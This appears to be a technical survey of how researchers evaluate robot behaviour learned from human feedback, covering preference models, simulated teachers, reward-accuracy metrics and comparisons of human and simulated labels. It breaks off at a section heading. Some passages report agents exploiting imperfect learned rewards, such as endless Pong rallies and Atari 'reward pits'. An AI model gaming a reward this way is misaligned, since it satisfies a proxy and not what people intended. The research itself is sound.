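# Evaluating learned robot behaviour with user studies

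## What it means for a learned behaviour to match a person's intent

Robots can learn how to behave from human feedback as well as from rules that engineers write in advance. A person shows the robot what to do, or says which of two attempts was better, and a learning algorithm uses that feedback to produce behaviour. Researchers who build these algorithms then have to judge whether the behaviour is what the person wanted, which is difficult because they cannot directly observe what a person wants and compare the robot's behaviour with it.

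*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm, by demonstration, to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. When the arm later works alone, it reliably keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person did care about the laptop, but controlling everything at once was hard, so the demonstrations didn't show it.

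### The reward-learning loop

The arm's movements come from a policy, the learned rule by which a robot chooses its actions. Behind the policy there is usually a reward function, which scores behaviour and which the robot then tries to maximise. In a follow-up on the coffee task, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built the reward from four features, or measurable aspects of the motion: horizontal distance from the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. The score of a whole movement, its return, is a weighted sum:

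$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + w_3\phi_3(\xi) + w_4\phi_4(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the movement, each $\phi$ is a feature summed along the path, and each $w$ is the weight the person gives that feature. Two people who want their coffee carried differently give the features different weights.

Reward learning means estimating a reward function from human feedback instead of writing it by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop of three parallel processes. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to score higher on the current reward estimate. In the second, the software selects pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The third refits the reward estimate to all the choices so far. The updated estimate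 changes the policy, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the estimated reward captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

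Comparisons like these come from preference queries, in which a person sees two or more robot behaviours and chooses the one they think is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. A rating scores a single behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10 in that paper's experiments. A demonstration shows the task done correctly. In a correction, the person improves the robot's own attempt, for instance by pushing the arm away from the laptop.

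Each kind of feedback has drawbacks. A choice between two options is easy to give but carries at most one bit of information. Ratings carry more in principle, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Demonstrating a task on an arm with many joints can take skill. Corrections can include changes the person didn't intend. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the algorithm has to infer which of the two changes they meant.

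### What a choice reveals about a preference

To estimate a reward from people's answers, an algorithm needs a model of how people answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips, and in a demonstration, they are all the movements the person could have shown. They also treat switching the robot off as a choice to have it stop where it is rather than carry on.

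For two behaviours A and B this gives the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard model in the field:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers A. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably their choices follow their own reward. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they pick the option with the higher reward almost every time.

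Suppose route A swings wide of the laptop and route B passes close to it. Both keep the cup level, worth 3 points each. Clearance from the laptop adds 2 points to A and 1 to B, so the returns are 5 and 4. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing A is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^4} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

So a person with these preferences still picks the worse route 27% of the time. At $\beta = 3$, this falls to 5%. Someone who puts no weight on the laptop gives both routes a return of 3 and chooses each half the time.

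The formula uses only the gap between the returns, so 105 against 104 gives the same 73%. Because $\beta$ multiplies the return, doubling every weight while halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or answers carefully. The formula also underestimates human error when the gap is large, because its predicted error rate falls towards zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the probability at 95% even for the most obvious comparison.

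The gap is more serious for the laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter, which represents how closely the person attended to it. If the person did not attend to the laptop at all, every possible laptop weight predicts the demonstrations equally well. The demonstrations would then be the same whether the person did not care about the laptop or cared but was busy with the cup. Fitting the model to them cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to ask the person.

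### Doing the task and doing it as the person wants

A robot arm can succeed at a task by most measures and still leave the person unhappy with it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons why someone might grab an arm while it is carrying a cup of coffee. The arm may be doing the task incorrectly, for example by holding the cup at an angle that will spill the coffee, or it may be doing the task against that person's preferences, for example by carrying the cup too far above the table. Any observer can check for a spill, but the right height depends on whose coffee it is. Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between people, between tasks and even from day to day.

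Writing the preference down as a reward function does not remove the gap. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anybody. Jeon and colleagues go further and treat a reward function written by a person as one more piece of evidence about what that person wants, like a demonstration or a shove. On this view, intent includes what people care about but failed to convey. That seems right for the laptop, but it also makes intent hard to measure.

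### Four yardsticks for intent

Researchers have mostly used four proxies for a person's intent: a reward function that the researchers choose themselves, the person's answers to further queries, the person's judgement of the finished behaviour, and the person's decision whether to use it.

A ground-truth reward is the reward function that an experimenter treats as correct. It gives exact scores. Christiano and colleagues, for example, could check whether a policy trained on comparisons earned nearly as much true reward as one trained directly on the true reward. However, the numerical measures built on a ground-truth reward have their own flaws.

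Scoring a learned behaviour against a known reward leaves out the person whose intent it should match. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can write the correct reward by hand, so success on tasks with a known reward gives little insight into accuracy elsewhere. Even the known rewards can represent human preferences poorly. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large motor torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty.

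Experimenters can also use a ground-truth reward in a study with people by assigning it to the participants. Losey and colleagues could not directly access their participants' preferences, so they chose the objective themselves, showed participants the intended motion and asked them to correct the robot arm towards it. In their coffee study, Merker and colleagues told 12 participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human. Such studies measure how well people can convey a goal that someone else gave them.

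Held-out queries test a learned reward against the participant's own preferences, without anyone needing to know the true weights. The researcher withholds some of a person's answers from the learning algorithm and checks whether the learned reward predicts them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, did this with a robot that serves drinks. Participants trained it as they preferred, answering ten queries for each version of the algorithm, and then answered ten random queries for validation.

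But prediction is an indirect test. If people answer according to the formula above, with $\beta = 1$, even a perfect reward estimate would mispredict 27% of answers to pairs whose rewards differ by one point. Wilde and colleagues add that a model that allows for very noisy answers is penalised little for wrong predictions, so its score can look better than it should. The queries also cover many behaviours, while the robot will perform only the one its learned reward ranks highest.

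*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) measured both prediction accuracy and participants' ratings in one study. The results suggest that methods can predict answers equally well but produce behaviour that people rate differently. The paper's own method predicted 74% of held-out answers, and participants gave its final behaviour a mean rating of 6.9. Two rival methods each predicted 62%, but their mean ratings were 3.4 and 5.1. The gap between those ratings is only suggestive, because each has a standard error of 0.7. The lowest-rated method's use of a linear reward may explain the gap. The highest value of a linear reward always lies at an edge of the range of options, so the reward can order many pairs correctly and still put its peak in the wrong place. The method occasionally did well, when a participant's preferred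 target was near the edge, and generally failed otherwise.

People's ratings of a robot's movement assess the behaviour directly. After each round of training, Wilde and colleagues showed participants the movement that the learned reward ranked best and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that it "fits my preferences on the task". Rewards learned from a slider, on which people could show how strongly they preferred one option, predicted held-out answers significantly better than rewards learned from plain choices, but the ratings of the resulting movements did not differ significantly.

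Human verdicts also work when no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 queries, which took less than an hour of feedback. The only way to judge the result was to have a person look at it.

A person's approval is a weak test of whether a robot's behaviour matches their intent if the robot also learned from that kind of approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) points out that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. If the camera angle hides how close the robot moves a cup to a laptop, the person will approve of the near miss during training and again during evaluation. Their approval also covers only what they saw, and a movement that suits one table may not suit another.

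People have to live with the result of choosing whether to use a behaviour, which makes the choice appealing evidence of whether the behaviour matches their intent. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 participants a joystick to steer a robot arm and a dial to set how much of each command came from the robot, from none to all. The dial gives a running record of how much help people want.

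How much control a user gives a robot arm depends on more than how well it moves, so someone may lower the robot's share even when its movements are faultless. When Collier and colleagues fixed the robot's share in part of their study, more robot control improved task performance but lowered participants' sense of agency, the experience of control over what happens. They also cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injury, in which full autonomy took significantly less effort but manual control had the higher mean satisfaction score.

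Familiarity also affects whether people choose to use a robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of blind people navigating with a robot, one participant was so used to asking people to move herself that she did not think to use the robot for this in the first week. By the second and third weeks, another participant left such interactions entirely to the robot, explaining that he had grown used to it and trusted it more. The choice also depends on the alternatives, since a person with no other way to fetch coffee will accept a mediocre robot arm.

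### Simulated teachers and user studies

Much of the evidence about reward learning comes from experiments with simulated teachers instead of people. A simulated teacher, often called an oracle, is a program that gives feedback using a known reward function or an optimal policy. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the oracle immediately picked whichever clip had earned the higher true reward. Metz and colleagues simulated other kinds of feedback as well. Their program produced ratings by sorting returns into ten equal-width bands, and took corrections from the best policies they had trained. Each of their datasets held 10,000 segments or clusters of behaviour, far more than most volunteers would be willing to review.

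In a user study, people give the feedback, experience the behaviour, or both. Tests with a simulated teacher rely on the ground-truth reward because a program cannot independently judge the behaviour or benefit from using the robot. A user study can use all four measures, but it has a ground-truth reward only if the experimenter assigns one.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, tested three methods for choosing which behaviours to show people, both in simulation and with users. In four simulated robot tasks, the method that picked the most informative queries recovered the simulated users' weights most accurately. Then 14 people taught real robots, on different tasks, and ranked the methods by which they preferred to use. That same method came last on average. Dennler and colleagues suggest that as its estimate approaches the person's preference, the most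 informative queries consist of behaviours that score near zero, so the person sees no progress even though the estimate is improving. The ranking concerns the experience of teaching more than the final behaviour, so it does not overturn the simulated result. Still, the two tests favour different methods. Every kind of evidence, from simulated answers to large comparisons by human evaluators, therefore needs to be judged by what it shows about the match between a robot's behaviour and what a person wanted from it.

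## Tests with simulated users and the measures they rely on

An experimenter builds a simulated teacher by choosing a ground-truth reward and hiding it from the learning algorithm. The teacher only has to add up that reward over each clip to answer a comparison, but it may need to be able to do the task to give other kinds of feedback. *CueLearner* (2025), for example, took its feedback on a billiards task from an agent that had already learned to play, and on a navigation task from a route planner.

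Researchers use simulated users partly because a known reward allows exact scoring, and partly to save human time. Learning algorithms depend on chance, so a fair comparison needs many runs with different random seeds, and *CueLearner* calls human annotators impractical for that many runs. In one benchmark, a robot manipulation task used up to 20,000 queries per run and ten runs per condition. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip study, one condition would take a person around 200 hours. Simulated users also answer every algorithm in the same way, without getting tired or learning from earlier rounds as a person would.

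### Teachers that make errors

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests learning from comparisons on two simulated walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Earlier work had mostly used a perfect simulated teacher, which always picks the clip with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* adds five parameters that make the teacher less perfect.

| Parameter | What it changes | Perfect teacher | Imperfect teacher |
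|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality, $\beta$ | How reliably the teacher picks the higher total | infinite | 1 |
| Discount, $\gamma$ | How much the early part of a clip counts | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mistake rate, $\epsilon$ | The chance of reversing the answer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | The teacher discards the query if both clips score below this | 0 | a tenth of the policy's current average |
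| Tie threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | The teacher calls the clips equal if their scores differ by less than this | 0 | a tenth of the policy's current average |

For each pair, the program first checks whether to skip the query, then whether to declare a tie. If it does neither, it draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's return replaced by a discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(A_t)$$

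Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r(A_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ of clip A. Finally, the program reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

The discount models a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. Clips in the walking tasks last 50 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last, and the final ten steps make up about 65% of the total.

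Rationality ($\beta$) and the mistake rate both produce wrong answers, but on different pairs. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher errs mostly on close comparisons, and less than 1% of the time when the clips differ by five points. A mistake rate of 0.1 reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the comparison. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the size of the rewards. Lee and colleagues rescale the skip and tie thresholds to each task, using the current policy's average return over a clip of that length, but they keep $\beta$ at 1 throughout, so the teacher can err often on one task and almost never on another.

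The benchmark scores the trained policy by its normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the policy trained on comparisons}}{\text{average true return of the policy trained on the ground-truth reward}}$$

On the manipulation tasks, the benchmark uses the success rate instead. Lee and colleagues compared an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with PEBBLE, a newer algorithm that explores before querying the teacher and reuses past experience. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, even if it skipped some queries or declared ties, but both often did badly when it could give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, a teacher that skipped queries or declared ties was more useful than a perfect one.

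With $\beta = 1$, the teacher answers using the same formula that both algorithms use to fit their rewards. Their model of the teacher had the right form, so their trouble seems to come from noise and a limited number of answers. The teacher with a 10% mistake rate does not follow this formula. Lee and colleagues varied one parameter at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that changing any one parameter may not reproduce how a real person behaves.

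### Scoring weights and scoring behaviour

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, researchers can score the estimated weights as well as the behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures in use in *Do we use the Right Measure?*. Here, $w$ denotes the true weights and $\hat{w}$ the estimated weights. The planner's best movement is $\xi^*$ under $w$ and $\hat{\xi}$ under $\hat{w}$. The true reward of a movement $\xi$ is $R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the vector of its features.

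Two measures compare the weights. Weight similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and mean squared weight error averages the squared differences over the $n$ features:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot w}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{w}_i - w_i)^2$$

Similarity runs from −1 to 1. Doubling every weight leaves the best movement unchanged, so it is sensible that the similarity does not change either, though the squared error does.

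Relative reward and regret compare the movements instead, and both use the true reward to do it:

$$\text{relative reward} = \frac{R(\hat{\xi})}{R(\xi^*)} \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = R(\xi^*) - R(\hat{\xi})$$

A perfect result is a relative reward of 1 or a regret of 0. If all the rewards are negative, as when every feature carries a penalty, researchers invert the ratio so that it still cannot exceed 1. Some papers also report relative regret, which is 1 minus the relative reward.

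Held-out prediction accuracy, which needs only a person's answers, is the share of $N$ withheld queries in which the learned reward $\hat{R}$ gives the chosen movement the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{R}(\text{chosen}_i) > \hat{R}(\text{rejected}_i)\right]$$

These measures are still in everyday use. Dennler and colleagues report both weight similarity and regret for their simulated users, and add a measure they call quality, the average true reward of the movements shown in each query. It tracks whether the options on offer get better as teaching goes on. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) computes regret over the robot's whole belief about the weights, averaging over every estimate the robot still considers possible:

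$$\text{expected regret} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{w} \sim \text{belief}}\left[R(\xi^*) - R(\hat{\xi})\right]$$

A robot that has found the right weights but remains unsure of them therefore scores worse than one that is confident and right.

### How two equally good estimates can behave differently

Weight similarity can be a poor measure of how well a robot behaves. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show this with a robot that drives at constant speed to a goal and can choose how tightly to turn. Its path is scored on two features, length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and lower is better for both. The user cares about both equally, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A, (0.4, 0.6), puts too much weight on a smooth ride, and estimate B, (0.6, 0.4), puts too much on a short path.

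By either measure of the weights, the estimates are equally good. The similarity for A is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.6^2}\,\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} = \frac{0.5}{0.51} \approx 0.98$$

and swapping the two numbers gives the same result for B. The mean squared error is 0.01 for both. The paths they produce are not equally good:

| Weights | Scene 1: reward | Relative reward | Regret | Scene 2: reward | Relative reward | Regret |
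|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | −5.84 | 1 | 0 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |
| A (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | 0.99 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| B (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |

(The paper's own table misprints a few of these figures, including B's relative reward in the second scene, which appears as 0.1. The ratios above follow from the rewards.)

In the first scene, B's regret is more than six times A's. Only the goal's position differs in the second scene, but there B is perfect and A is worse. An experimenter who tested in only one scene would therefore pick A or B depending on which scene it was.

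The planner does not turn weights into movements smoothly, so the size of an error in the weights may be a poor guide to its effect on the robot's behaviour. Many different weights can lead to the same path. A robot going around an obstacle may take the same tight detour for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side of the obstacle once the weight on path length passes some threshold. An error in the weights does no harm unless it crosses a threshold, in which case it may make the path much worse. Where the thresholds lie depends on the scene.

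Two theorems in the paper give worst cases for this. Under the first, regret has no upper limit if weight similarity is below 1, however close it is to 1. As a made-up example, suppose a direct route has length 9 and jerk 19, and a smooth route has length 20 and jerk 10. Under the true weights the direct route costs 14 and the smooth one 15, so the user wants the direct route. Under estimate A the costs are 15 and 14, so the robot takes the smooth route, and the regret is 1. If the two routes differed a hundred times as much in both length and jerk, the regret would be 100, but the weight similarity would still be 0.98.

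The theorem ranges over every possible planning problem, which makes it less alarming for any particular robot. Because the estimate ranks $\hat{\xi}$ at least as high as $\xi^*$, the regret obeys

$$\text{regret} \le \lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert \times \lVert \phi(\xi^*) - \phi(\hat{\xi}) \rVert$$

When a workspace limits how much paths can differ, close weights also limit the loss, but weight similarity alone doesn't show how large the loss can be.

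The second theorem shows that a high relative reward in a training scene does not guarantee a high one in a test scene, where it can be as low as 0. For example, if the training scene has only one feasible route, every estimate gets full reward there, even one that ignores jerk. If the test scene then has one route of length 9 and jerk 1,000 and another of length 10 and jerk 10, using the estimate that ignores jerk leads to the first route, which is shorter. The true costs of the two routes are 504.5 and 10, so the relative reward is 0.02.

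Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also checked how the measures relate in randomly generated problems. They used the path planner with a third feature (closeness to people), a driving simulator with four features and a drinks-serving arm with eight. For each problem they drew 100 random weight vectors, treating some as simulated users and all 100 as possible estimates. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, for 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table gives mean correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation between two quantities is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only whether they rise together.

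| Robot problem | Weight similarity and relative reward: Pearson | Spearman | Relative reward in training and test scenes: Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Weight similarity is only weakly informative about behaviour. Its correlation with relative reward also varied widely around the averages, from −0.39 to 0.97 for individual users and scenes. In some path-planning scenes, one user's estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward range. In other scenes, almost any estimate with a similarity above 0.5 was close to optimal. Reward carried over fairly well from training to test for serving drinks, and in driving the estimates at least kept roughly the same order.

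The experiment used random estimates instead of learned ones. Many of these are terrible, whereas a working algorithm's estimates would cluster near the true weights, where the correlation could be higher or lower. The problems are also simple. Even so, the practical lesson seems sound. Besides weight similarity, researchers should report regret or relative reward, measured in several scenes that the algorithm did not train on. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing some of those scenes deliberately to expose errors.

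### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

Weight similarity and regret both require the true weights, which a real person cannot supply. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that asks only for a ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of behaviours that a person has compared, ranks the same pairs by their return under the reward function, and measures the agreement:

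$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ counts the pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ counts the pairs on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward function scores as ties, and $Y_0$ counts the pairs that only the person scores as ties. The result ranges from −1, a complete reversal, to 1.

The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

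When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the prediction accuracy minus 1, so the new measure is closely related to held-out accuracy. It adds a way to handle ties and a proof about which changes to a reward don't affect it. Multiplying the reward by a positive number has no effect. Neither does potential-based shaping, a common trick for speeding up training, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Shaping assigns a number to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to the robot's reward at each step. Over a long run these additions cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. Comparing the original and shaped reward functions number by number would show a difference, although they rank all the behaviours identically.

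Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. In their within-subjects study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for an agent in a small grid world, where it has to find food but cannot eat while thirsty. Participants first saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 behaviours and then chose the reward function that fitted it better, four times in each condition. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Average workload on a 7-point scale was 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83 respectively. Participants also took less time on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not significant, and the measured time did not include producing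 the ranking.

The researchers generated the "domain expert's" ranking from the task's own score, the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, rather than collecting it from a person. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the measure, but provides little evidence about whether it tracks what somebody wants.

A follow-up, Muslimani, Du and colleagues' *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the game's eight reward weights to fit those preferences, six with the coefficient and five without. Policies trained on the rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other group, and the group with the coefficient reported 30%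 less workload. The difference in landings was significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but the sample was very small. The mean and standard error for the group without the coefficient are both 0.20, which is about what would result if one participant's reward function were nearly perfect and the other four were useless.

The coefficient's reliability depends on the comparisons used to compute it. In the grid world, scores from 12 behaviours correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a full ranking of 12 contains 66 pairs, and a harder task may need more. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to discard bad ones before training. When they checked the coefficient against 400 preferences from a vision-language model, it took about 100 comparisons to predict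 comfortably better than chance which reward function would produce the preferred driver. They had collected at most 40 in their main experiments, so they concluded that using the coefficient to discard reward functions had probably not helped much.

Researchers can also apply the coefficient to two reward functions, without a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare learned rewards with the simulator's own. PEBBLE's learned reward scored 0.88 on a running task and 0.35 on a humanoid standing task. Both scores cover only behaviours that occurred during training, so they have the same weakness as a test in a single scene.

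### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these measures assess how well an algorithm recovered a reward. In simulation, the experimenter also decides how that reward produces feedback, and the algorithm usually assumes a similar process. Real people will depart from that assumption, and theorists disagree about how much harm this does.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied learning from demonstrations, beginning with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value. This person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data and almost nowhere else.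 Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since someone who often makes one precise movement would normally make similar ones too.

They then prove a more hopeful result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one thing rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become attractive again. Under that assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

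where $\theta^*$ and $\hat{\theta}$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds, and $D$ is the average gap between the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction of it (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails, but it held up well in their experiments. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, who cared too much about immediate rewards, or who were still learning the task. In each case small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

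They also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the reward shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate these players. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the "person" was a single policy fitted to everyone's games together.

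Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring error as the distance between parameters because two reward functions can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's reason is close to this one. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only if the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

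On this measure, assuming the wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless if people choose noisily according to the standard formula, because the algorithm still recovers the right ordering of policies. But errors in the discount rate matter. This rate sets how much a person cares about later rewards, and if the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong one, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. At that distance, the two rewards are close to unrelated. An error about how actions change the world has the same effect.

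Potential-based shaping explains the discount result. At any one discount rate, infinitely many reward functions produce the same behaviour because they differ only by shaping terms that cancel. At a slightly different rate, the terms do not fully cancel, and because they can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the actual preference.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate ask what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous shaping terms that no engineer would consider. They note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the set still contains the true reward. Limiting a robot arm's reward function to four features is a drastic restriction of this kind. Hong and colleagues study average error in cases where the data identify a single reward. Which result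 better describes a household robot depends on how rich its reward function is, which can't be settled by theory alone.

In experiments from *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming noisy rationality badly damaged inference when the simulated person had a different bias, both in random decision problems and in a driving task. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. If this holds for real people, finding out which kinds of error they make is more urgent than measuring exactly how strong each one is.

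A simulated test can therefore show that an algorithm works if its model of people is right, and how quickly its performance falls under the errors the experimenter thought to include. It is also a good way to reject algorithms, since one that cannot learn from a simulated teacher built to its own assumptions is unlikely to learn from a person. But every teacher in *B-Pref* has a fixed reward, which it applies to everything in the clip. A simulated version of the person with the coffee cup would take the laptop into account in every answer, however much attention the cup needed.

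## The same algorithm trained on simulated and on human labels

To find out how much the differences between simulated teachers and people matter, researchers can train the same algorithm once on a simulated teacher's labels (its recorded answers to preference queries) and once on people's labels, then compare the two policies. Most of these comparisons score both policies by the task reward, the hand-written reward function that comes with a simulated task. The simulated labels come from that same function, so the policy trained on them has a built-in advantage.

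### Early comparisons on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared simulated and human labels on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task and typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer a query. On the robot tasks, human labels were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. On most of the games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 3,300 simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation.

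Human labels worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only to break ties. The task reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The contractors therefore followed a slightly different objective from the one used for scoring, and the robot scored higher as a result. Human labels also helped in Enduro, a driving game in which an untrained agent rarely passes another car by chance. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the policy beat one trained directly on the game's score. Rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself is called reward shaping.

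The evidence is limited because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with simulated labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. One of the researchers also provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

Human shaping can also do harm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels. Human labels did better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. This could happen if the reward model rewards the agent for heading towards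 something, and the agent earns that reward repeatedly without ever arriving. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the rewards it adds cancel out, but rewards learned from people's preferences need not.

Ibarz and colleagues also used the simulated labels as a control. They list four reasons why a policy trained on human labels might score badly:

- the reward model does not fit the labels
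- the agent fails to maximise the learned reward
- people make labelling mistakes
- people want something other than a high score.

A perfect simulated teacher rules out the last two causes of failure. If training works with its labels but fails with human labels, the first two causes are unlikely to explain the failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found signs of the last two. People penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not, and training on this game was very sensitive to labelling errors.

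### A crowd teaches a simulated walker

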